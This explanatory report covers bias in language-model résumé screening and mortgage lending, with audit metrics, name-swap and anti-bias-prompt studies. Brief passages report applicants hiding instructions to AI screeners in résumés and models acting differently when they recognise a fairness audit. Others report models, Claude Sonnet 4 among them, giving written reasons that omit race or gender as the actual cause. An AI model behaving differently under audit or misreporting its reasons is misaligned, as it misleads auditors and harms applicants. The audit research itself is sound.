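# Guardrails and verification for AI decisions in hiring and credit

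## How training data shapes a decision, and what can be checked

Employers and lenders have long used statistical models to sort applications. Many newer tools use large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions. An employer can give such a model a job description and a résumé and get back a yes, a no or a score out of 100. A lender can do much the same with a credit file.

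Instructions to a model never cover every consideration. A recruiter's prompt may list the required skills without specifying how much a two-year gap in employment should count, so the weight of that gap depends on the model's training. What a model tends to decide when its instructions leave room is called its default, or by some researchers a training-data prior. (In lending, "default" also means a borrower's failure to repay.) A default becomes a fairness problem when it leads to fewer favourable decisions for one group of applicants than for another with the same qualifications, even if nobody intended this. Many of the tools that engineers use to restrict a model, such as permission systems and input filters, come from computer security, whose practitioners assume that somebody is trying to break in. It is unclear how many of those tools also work against unfair defaults that nobody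 intended.

### One job application and one loan application

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) divides a résumé-screening system into five parts: intake, controls on permissions and on the origin of each input, the model that evaluates, the record of its assessment, and the review that leads to action. One of the 14 roles in the paper's experiment is backend software engineer. When someone applies for such a job, intake software collects the résumé and prepares its text. The text includes evidence of qualifications (three years of development in Go, SQL, automated testing), but also the applicant's name and anything else the applicant chose to write. The model evaluates the text against the job requirements and the employer's screening rules, and returns a judgment in the form the employer requested. If the judgment is a number, a threshold turns it into a decision. A recruiter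 may review the result, and the applicant either gets an interview or does not. Months later, the employer may have a performance rating for an applicant it hired, which can become training data for the next model.

The score threshold can determine whether a candidate is shortlisted. Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times through each of four models. MiniMax-M3 gave an engineer's complete résumé a mean score of 72.0, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a yes or no instead, it shortlisted both versions every time. The cutoff that best matched a model's scores to its own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who kept DeepSeek's cutoff of 73 after switching to MiniMax would reject the complete résumé at its mean score of 72.0.

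A loan application follows the same steps. The lender collects income, debts and payment history, a conventional scoring model or a language model estimates the risk of non-payment, and a threshold separates approvals from refusals. An underwriter may review the borderline files. Researchers have measured racial gaps in how language models treat mortgage files. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes the model in such systems as a decision node that a workflow calls repeatedly, passing the result on without a person reading every case. Lenders, like employers, see outcomes only for the applicants they accept. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so the lender never learns whether they would have paid.

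### Where a default enters

That missing record is one way past decisions shape new ones. A conventional model learns to predict recorded outcomes, called labels, and earlier decisions affected those outcomes. Zhang and Coston (2026) call this decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* They write X for what the file shows about a person, Y for the recorded outcome, and Y(0) for the outcome the person would have had without intervention. The decision-maker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. A model that learns from all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under whatever past decision-makers did. For example, patients who received intensive care did better because of the care, so they look low-risk in the data.

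The usual remedy is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. This works if two conditions hold. Given X, the past decision must carry no further information about the outcome, and every kind of person must have had some chance of not receiving the intervention. The equivalent for a lender is to train only on approved loans. The first condition then fails whenever loan officers acted on information outside the file, and the second fails for any kind of applicant the lender never approved.

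A label can also measure the wrong thing. Zhang and Coston cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients, but at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker.

Language models now write a good deal of prediction code, so a default of this kind can enter before any scoring model exists. Zhang and Coston had 11 models write such code for child-welfare, healthcare and employment data. Without a hint in the prompt, the first six models never dealt with decision dependency in the child-welfare and healthcare cases, and did so in 20% of employment cases. The five newer models dealt with it in 23% of child-welfare cases, 2% of healthcare cases and 78% of employment cases. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%.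 In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the text acknowledged the problem but the code didn't fix it, so a reviewer who read only the explanation could miss the error.

A language model that screens résumés directly may never have seen the employer's records, but it brings associations from its pretraining text. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a name-swap test in which 14 models were told to act as a hiring manager and given pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave callbacks to candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. Economists who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. The similarity suggests that the model had absorbed human hiring patterns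 from text, but this is evidence from a single model, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

Base models have had only pretraining, so they show its effects more clearly, but the findings are mixed. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which compares models before and after later training, found callback gaps of −7.1 points for the base version of Gemma 3 and −6.5 points for that of Granite 4, where negative gaps disadvantage the protected group. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found only small demographic effects in their base models. Those effects offer little reassurance, because qualifications also had almost no effect on the models' decisions.

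After pretraining, developers train the model further on curated examples and ratings, partly to suppress prejudice. Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using profiles that explicitly state race, sex and disability. The later training makes a model usable as a screener by increasing the weight it gives to qualifications, which rose by 235–352%. It also made the advantage of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. The instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier field experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

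Other studies found the same pattern for race and sex. In Gao and colleagues' panel, every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial biases, all favouring the minority group. The researchers hypothesise that overcorrection in safety training may be the cause, and note that a clean test would need base models for comparison. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs come close to that test, and their results support the hypothesis.

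In *Monocultural Biases*, eight of ten models moved against older applicants after the later training, while Gemma 3 and Granite 4 moved close to neutral, at −0.2 and +1.0. For disability, Wang and colleagues found a possible cause in the training data of Olmo 3, a model family whose data are public. In the safety portion of those data, passages that argue for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. An auditor therefore cannot infer the direction of a bias from the history of discrimination, and a test that checks only for bias in the historical direction would miss much of what these researchers found.

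### Guardrails, gates and verification

A guardrail is any rule or mechanism, inside or outside the model, that restricts what the model's output can do. For example, a rule might let the model recommend rejecting an applicant but allow only a recruiter to do it. A gate is a point where a decision, or a whole system, waits until it meets a stated condition. For example, an employer might not put a résumé screener into use until its result on a name-swap test is below a set limit. Verification means collecting evidence that a configured system decides as its operator says it does. Gates depend on verification because someone has to establish that the condition is met. The law requires evidence from verification for some systems in banking and in the European Union.

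Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the model as configured, meaning together with its screening rules, prompts, permissions and form of judgment. Their results support this. When they showed two résumés side by side, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first. Evidence about how a model scores résumés one at a time therefore doesn't show how it will rank them.

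Controls can act at four places in the pipeline. At the input, an operator can strip names or mark the résumé as information for the model to use, not instructions to follow. The model can be trained further or changed through activation editing, which alters its internal numerical state while it runs to weaken a concept such as race. Output controls include adjusted thresholds, filters, and deferral, in which the system passes a case on without deciding it. The remaining controls govern people, setting who may grant an exception, review a refusal, or hear an appeal. A default can pass through several of these controls unchanged. Stripping the name leaves other signals of race, such as a school or an address, and a permission check finds no violation when an authorised recruiter submits an honest résumé.

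### Measuring a tilt

Verification requires a number, such as the impact ratio, that can be compared with a limit. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer shortlists 50% of one group and 42% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. If a more selective employer shortlists 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70.

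Under US guidelines dating from 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb appears in *Information on impact* (2010), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The first employer passes with a gap of eight percentage points, while the second fails with a gap of three. The result also depends on whether one compares selections or refusals, since the second employer's refusal rates of 90% and 93% are almost the same.

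A difference smaller than the guidelines' threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The agencies usually look first at the whole selection process and don't examine its components if the whole shows no adverse impact. A biased model can therefore go unnoticed if a later interview stage offsets its bias.

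The rule's official standing is now weak. The Justice Department concluded on June 9, 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The statute behind the guidelines remains in force, so an employer can still face a disparate impact claim, meaning a claim that a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The impact ratio is a useful calculation even without the guidelines.

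### Why single cases do not show it

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a gap in selection rates is real or a product of chance. For two groups of equal size, with true selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of applications needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when no gap exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap. With rates of 51% and 49%, the bracket is about 0.50 and the squared gap is 0.0004, which gives roughly 9,800 applications per group. Because the gap is squared, a gap five times as wide needs about one twenty-fifth of the data.

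| Selection rates | Gap in points | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 2 | 0.96 | passes | about 9,800 |
| 10% and 7% | 3 | 0.70 | fails | about 1,350 |
| 50% and 42% | 8 | 0.84 | passes | about 605 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 0.82 | passes | about 390 |

An employer who receives 200 applications a month from the smaller group would need about four years to detect the two-point gap, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, which may explain even a gap that is clearly not due to chance.

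Name-swap tests avoid much of this problem. Both applications in a pair have the same qualifications, so only pairs that receive different decisions contribute to the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues found 1,396 such pairs among 24,024. The White-sounding name got the callback in 953 of them and the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point gap. Because so few pairs received different decisions, about 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect the gap at the same power. However, the applications are artificial, so the results apply to real applications only to the extent that the two are similar.

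The same counts show that a single case reveals little about the general tilt. In 94% of the pairs, the name made no difference to the decision. Where it did, nearly a third of the cases went against the general tilt. A single case can also show a large gap when there is no general tilt. Roy and colleagues swapped Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes for other surnames and found no significant effect overall. Yet one model scored otherwise identical résumés at 55 for "Pooja Nadar", a surname in the protected group, and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Another model produced a gap of the same size in the opposite direction for a different pair. Somebody who complained about either result would be right about that case but could not infer the average effect from it.

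Reading the model's stated reasons is a poor substitute. *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports biases that the models did not mention in their reasoning, and Roy and colleagues often found decisions that were inconsistent with their justifications.

### How a default differs from an attack

Security work starts from a threat model, a statement of who might interfere with a system, what they can do and what they want. Someone attacking a résumé screener wants a particular result and changes something to get it, such as the text of a document or the permissions on an account. That change departs from normal operation, so defenders look for anomalies. When they close one route, the attacker tries another, so security testers care more about the worst case than the average.

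When a model has learned a default bias from its training data, the model file is still the one the vendor shipped, the user has the right permissions and the résumé is genuine. The bias is present every time the model runs, even though it alters few decisions, so the record of normal operation already includes it. A search for anomalies doesn't find the bias because it compares new cases with that record.

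In other respects, a default is easier to handle than an adversary. It does not adapt to the test or move elsewhere after a fix, so measurements accumulate, and last month's name-swap test remains informative as long as nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the form of judgment. An average is also the right thing to measure, because no adversary is choosing the worst case. A default is serious because it can affect applicants at many firms. Wang and colleagues point out that human hiring discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, whereas the patterns they measured appeared across every vendor they tested. An applicant who loses out at one firm can face the same bias at the next.

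Nobody steers the result through the default itself, but four parties around it may act strategically, including applicants and insiders. Some applicants have tried to influence the outcome by hiding instructions to AI screeners in their résumés, a form of prompt injection. Insiders can ask the system for things outside their authority. Roy and colleagues note that a request to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate is an attack when an ordinary evaluator makes it but a valid exception when an authorised administrator does, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot tell the two apart.

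Vendors under audit have a reason to choose the job roles, threshold, and form of judgment that make their product look best. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that clearing a system in one format does not certify it for the other formats a workflow may use. A vendor therefore has considerable room to get a favorable audit without falsifying a result.

A model can behave differently under audit without intending to, because training may have left it with one pattern of behaviour on prompts that look like fairness tests and another on ordinary work. Current models identify an undisguised audit almost every time, so some auditors now use disguised audits, in which no single prompt looks like a test for bias.

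## Mortgage applications: a racial gap and a one-sentence instruction

Even an undisguised audit can expose a large racial gap, at least in models from 2023 and 2024. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) sent language models mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race on a separate line. They also tested whether adding one sentence telling the model to use no bias would close the gap. The latest full version of the paper, from August 2025, covers eight models. The researchers chose mortgages as a test case because strict rules govern the task and those rules are in the models' training text. They don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model as an underwriter.

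### The gap when the file states race

US lenders report mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Bowen and colleagues drew 1,000 real applications from the 2022 data, all for 30-year loans on a main home. The public data omit credit scores, so the researchers assigned their own. Each application appeared with a score of 640, 715 and 790, and with the applicant labelled Black or white. That makes six versions of each application and 6,000 in all. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to return a 1 or a 0 for approval and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The researchers then estimated

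y = β₁ × CreditScore + β₂ × Black + φ + u

In this equation, y is the model's answer, Black is 1 if the application is labeled Black and 0 otherwise, φ is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 underlying loans, and u is the error. Because φ absorbs everything the six versions of a loan share, β₂ measures the effect of the race label alone.

In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of those labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. Its interest rates were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher for Black applicants. A 61-point rise in credit score, one standard deviation in this sample, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points. Labelling an applicant Black rather than white therefore lowered approvals about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score (0.085 / 0.043 × 61), and raised interest rates about as much as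 a 30-point drop. The paper's introduction cites a 52-point drop for approvals, which is an average across models.

The model approved 87% of Black applicants and 96% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is about 0.91, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but the model refused Black applicants about three times as often as white applicants (13% versus 4%).

The gap was widest for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, it was 13.3 points for approvals and 47 basis points for interest rates. On a loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than a white borrower with the same file. For applicants whose debts were high relative to their income, the approval gap reached about 15 points. The approval gap was smaller among strong applications partly because the model approved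 nearly all of them, which left little room for a difference. In a logistic model, which measures effects on the odds of approval, the race penalty hardly varied with debt. Interest rates have no such limit, but the gap in rates was also larger for riskier loans.

The other models varied widely:

| Model | Approved, white | Approved, Black | Approval gap in points | Rate gap in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
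| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | not significant | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8b | 100% | 100% | none | 7 |
| Llama 3 70b | 99% | 99% | not significant | 24 |

All eight models set higher rates for Black applicants, including the three with no measurable approval gap, so an audit of approvals alone would have missed the disparity in those three. More advanced models were not reliably fairer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a far wider approval gap than the smaller Sonnet, and it gave a usable answer for only 74% of the applications labelled Black, against nearly 100% of those labelled white. In a working system, those missing answers could delay decisions for Black applicants.

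When Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment in July 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown to 13.5 points and its rate gap to 44 basis points. They mention changes to the model and randomness as possible causes. A second July run, with a setting that makes answers more variable, gave an approval gap of 12.9 points, so randomness probably explains little of the increase. A lender who tested the system in April would have underestimated the July gap.

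### What the added sentence did

Bowen and colleagues placed the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions and left the race label in the file. They tested this only on GPT-4 Turbo, with the same 6,000 applications.

With the instruction, the approval gap disappeared at both low and high credit scores, and the rate gap shrank by about 60%, from 35 to 14 basis points. On a $334,000 loan at 4.78%, the average rate in 2022, the remaining 14 basis points come to about $28 a month, or about $10,000 over 30 years. As a side effect, the instruction also lowered white applicants' rates by 11 basis points.

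A more legalistic instruction worked less well. When told to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA" (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act), the model closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. Much of that came from treating white applicants worse. Their approvals fell by 4.2 points, while Black applicants' approvals rose by only 1.9. Rates rose by about 18 basis points for white applicants and 7 or 8 for Black applicants, so Black borrowers would have paid more than with no instruction. An auditor who looks only at the gap can't see that white applicants' approvals fell or that both groups' rates rose.

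### Names and cities in place of a race label

Lenders rarely give a model an explicit race label, but they routinely give it names and addresses. In one variant, Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with names that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applications with Black-sounding names 1.3 percentage points less often and set their interest rates 10 basis points higher. In another variant, they gave the applicant's city instead, comparing the cities with the largest and smallest Black populations in each state. Rates were 6 basis points higher in the city with more Black residents, and the difference in approvals was not significant.

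City is a weak signal of race in this test, because in twelve states the two cities differed by less than five percentage points in their share of Black residents. Names and cities may also carry some information about risk that isn't in the rest of the file, but the model reacted to them even when income, debts and credit score were identical. The researchers didn't test the no-bias sentence on these versions, which are the closest to ordinary lending, so its effect there is unknown.

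### Withholding race from the model

A lender can leave race out of the file, as fair-lending law already leads lenders to do, instead of telling a model to ignore it. Security engineers similarly give a program only the data it needs. This works well for a password, which the program can't reconstruct from other fields, but race is harder to withhold because so much else in the file correlates with it.

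To test race-blind recommendations, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages. The records supplied real credit scores and showed who later fell behind on payments. With race left out, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rate was 0.55 percentage points higher on average for each additional point the real lender charged relative to the market. The model's rates also predicted late payment, though they added little once the researchers accounted for credit scores.

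The race-blind rates were still 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average. After controls for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), the gap was 5.5 basis points and no longer statistically significant. The same controls reduced the real lenders' gap from 15 basis points to about 3. When the researchers put each borrower's true race back into the file, the model's gap was 68 basis points before the controls and 43 after. Withholding race therefore removed most of the gap that the controls could not explain.

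Automated underwriting in the US mortgage market has excluded race for years. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined confidential records from 2018 and 2019, when lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. The automated systems of the government-backed mortgage programmes are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, yet they approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often than white applicants. Black applicants' credit scores averaged more than 40 points lower. After accounting for the automated recommendation and the risk factors in the data, the study found that the refusal rate was 2 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for comparable white applicants, and about 1 percentage point higher for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of lending in the early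 1990s had put the unexplained gap for Black and Hispanic applicants at about 8 percentage points.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

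Anonymous applications allow a cleaner comparison, because the same platform operates with and without names. Kabir and Ruan (2023), in *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit*, studied an online loan platform in Singapore. When lenders could see names, ethnic minority applicants were 10.6% less likely to get an online offer than otherwise identical majority applicants, and anonymity eliminated the difference. The journal version says only that anonymity substantially reduced it. Lenders still met applicants in person to verify their identity before paying out a loan, so anonymity only delayed when they learned an applicant's ethnicity. Even so, the gap in completed loans shrank. High-income minority applicants gained more than low-income ones, which suggests, according to the World Bank's *Anonymous loan applications*, that lenders relied more on objective measures of risk.

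### Real risk, proxies, or both

Suppose a race-blind model rejects more Black applicants than white ones. It may be responding to smaller savings, which make missed payments more likely. It may also be penalizing applicants for a ZIP code that doesn't predict repayment among people with the same savings, in which case the ZIP code is a proxy for race. A single field can both predict risk and act as a proxy, as when an area's housing market makes loans there riskier and the area's name also indicates an applicant's likely race.

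Bhutta and colleagues looked for real risk factors missing from their data. The automated systems are not given applicants' race, so a racial gap in their recommendations among applicants who are similar in the researchers' data points to something else in the file, such as cash reserves. The researchers then ranked lenders by how likely they were to refuse white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. Strict lenders' loans also performed better than their recorded risk predicted. This suggests that the remaining 1–2 points partly reflect real risk and overstate disparate treatment, meaning different decisions because of race. These findings do not establish whether each strict standard is justified, especially where the government bears most of the loss.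 The risk factors themselves may also reflect earlier discrimination, for example in the labour market.

Repayment data could in principle separate risk from proxies. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in late payment between Black and white borrowers, but their margin of error was about eight percentage points either way, and the average late-payment rate was about 10%. Their sample also included only approved loans.

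Withholding race can also make a score less accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform whose model excluded race and gender. The model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but fair-lending rules keep that information out of the model.

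### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Several studies from 2026 address this, but each changes the task or how race appears in the file, and their results are mixed.

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the closest comparison because it states race outright and uses recent large models. Eighteen models rated an applicant for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants on average, and 14 of the 18 models favoured them, though Claude Sonnet 5 favoured white applicants. The overall reversal resembles the one Gao and colleagues found in hiring. However, every applicant had the same sound finances, with a credit score of 680 and no late payments in five years, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's gap was largest for risky loans. A prompt that lists race, sex and age is also easy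 for a current model to recognise as a test.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used names to signal race and found no approval gap in Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. However, the model still encoded race internally, and editing its activations could make that information change decisions. Names did matter in a narrower mortgage task in *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which asked models which bank deposits might be of foreign origin. The models flagged 13.3% of deposits linked to English names and 77% of those linked to non-English names. A flag can bring extra scrutiny before anyone decides whether to approve the application.

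The gaps were largest when the signal was a neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large minority populations. They gave each application twice to four small open models, once with the original area's figures and once with those of a mostly white area of similar income in the same city region. Three models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, 20.6 percentage points for Hispanic areas in New York.

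The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in decisions, but its reasons for refusal differed by area. The reason was "Other" in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York, against 7.7% for the matched white areas. A refused applicant can't act on that reason or easily dispute it. A version of Llama adapted for finance gave credit history as a reason more often for minority areas. The prompt contained no credit history that could justify the difference, which is strong evidence that the model used a proxy.

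These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The applications had no credit scores, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The models were also small, and the researchers did not use each model's own chat format. The studies show that racial gaps persist in some models and tasks. They don't show that GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap persists in today's leading models, and Chupilkin's results suggest that the average gap in those models may now be reversed.

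### What one tested prompt can certify

A sentence in a prompt is a weak guardrail against an attacker, who can add another sentence to counter it. The approval gap came from the model's default behavior, and no one was trying to counter the instruction, which helps explain how a single sentence could remove the gap. But nothing outside the model enforces that sentence. Its effect depends on how training has shaped the model's response to such words, and a lender can learn that only by testing.

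Agarwal and colleagues tested three anti-bias instructions, and none reduced the gap in all four models. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Alibaba's Qwen 2.5's from 4.1 to 4.6. Asking for fair decisions that comply with ECOA raised Qwen's gap to 6.8, and telling the model to act as a fair-lending examiner raised Llama's to 14.1. Under the ECOA wording, the models also gave "Other" as a reason more often for minority areas. The chat format may have weakened the instructions, so these results don't prove the same wording would fail in a properly configured system. Instructions have also failed in hiring tests once the prompts included realistic detail.

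Other fixes can be just as specific to one model. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tried rewriting consumer-finance complaints in one standard style before a model decided on a remedy. In GPT-4o-mini, this cut the education gap by 94% and the social-status gap by 87%, though both were already small. In another model, it reversed two gaps.

The result for GPT-4 Turbo therefore supports a claim only about approvals by that model, in the version available in April 2024, on files that state race and follow one template. Even there, the test could have missed a remaining gap of about one point, because the standard error on the original approval gap was half a point. The whole approval gap was only 1.3 points when names signaled race. The model would also fail a test that required equal interest rates. A lender that wants to rely on such an instruction would have to test it on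 its own files, with the names and addresses they contain, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

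## Hiring prompts with realistic detail: instructions that stopped working

An anti-bias instruction that works in a short test prompt can fail in a prompt that resembles a real employer's. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on résumé screening with four commercial models and four downloadable ones. With four different anti-bias instructions, the models showed almost no racial or gender gap in simple prompts. When the researchers added a company's name and a page about its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. They then removed most of the gap in the downloadable models by changing the models' internal activity while they ran.

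### Adding a company to the prompt

The simple prompts were modelled on earlier bias tests. The model acted as a screening agent, read one of 111 real IT résumés, and answered yes or no on whether to offer an interview. Each résumé appeared under names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate. The shortest of the four anti-bias instructions was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs. Two of the four explicitly ruled out both favouring and disfavouring disadvantaged groups. Under these conditions, the racial gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less.

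Karvonen and Marks kept the same four instructions in the realistic prompts but added job locations and culture text from the public careers pages of companies such as Meta and General Motors. In some prompts, they also instructed the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With Meta's text, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, and gaps of 6–9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, but gaps reached 15 points with single instructions.

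Every gap that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. GPT-4 Turbo's gap in mortgage approvals instead favoured white over Black applicants.

The results for the two kinds of prompt may differ partly because the simple one was lenient. With it, the four downloadable models recommended interviews for 86–95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. With realistic detail, Mistral's average fell to 40%. An 11-point gap around that average means interview recommendation rates of about 45% for Black candidates and 34% for white candidates, an impact ratio of roughly 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. But leniency can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B also developed a gap while still recommending 83% of candidates.

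The details also interacted in ways an employer would struggle to predict. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's text disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were causing the gaps, so they deleted all of them, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

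### Later tests of wording and instructions

Wording does affect how some models treat candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to penalise the same candidates. These tests labelled each candidate's group explicitly, which may explain why wording had more influence than in the Meta test. An employer could apparently reverse the direction of a gap by rewriting the advertisement, without changing the model or the instruction.

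*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-language résumés for Japanese companies. All five favoured women, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Such instructions can therefore also fail outside American companies and English prompts.

Newer models often show smaller gaps, but the tests differ. *Biases in the Blind Spot* reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés with seven models and found gaps of 3–5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. Its models reasoned before answering, which had reduced the gap in some earlier tests. Its strict statistical filters could also have hidden some effects. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or gender in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. Their prompt named the firm, job title and location but had no culture text, no demand for the top 10% and no anti-bias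 instruction. The result is encouraging for that short prompt, but an employer with a longer one would still have to test it.

### A college in place of a name

An employer might try to stop a model from reacting to names by deleting them. Karvonen and Marks tested whether that would be enough. They removed personal details from the résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The colleges have broadly similar academic standing, and each pair has one in Washington and one in Atlanta.

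With Meta's text in the prompt, the downloadable models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models had inferred race. The activation edit described below provides stronger evidence. It removed most of the college gap by targeting a race signal that the researchers had found with entirely different material.

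Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found a similar link inside a model that set interest rates on loans. They measured how strongly each word in the prompt activated the model's representation of race. Activation was strong at the name of the applicant's university, either Howard or the mostly white Brigham Young, and weak elsewhere. Deleting the college as well would remove this signal but also a qualification, and a redacted résumé can still contain other signals of group membership.

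### Written reasons that leave out the cause

Many screening systems ask the model to explain its decision, but a recruiter may not catch bias by reading the explanation. Karvonen and Marks looked only at explanations from settings with a significant gap, searching them for keywords and having GPT-4o review them. None mentioned race or gender.

They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which had received training meant to improve its reasoning. In one setting, it recommended Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often. Its answer changed with the candidate's group on 63 résumés, and it never acknowledged the group in its reasoning on them. One résumé described about 20 years of technical work in the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview despite "some format issues". When the name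 was Todd Baker, it cited the outdated format and the military background as reasons to reject. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to be suspicious.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that whether a model needs written reasoning depends on the task. It may need written steps to solve a hard mathematics problem, but it can decide yes or no on a résumé without them, so any reasoning it writes about the résumé can be a justification produced to fit the answer.

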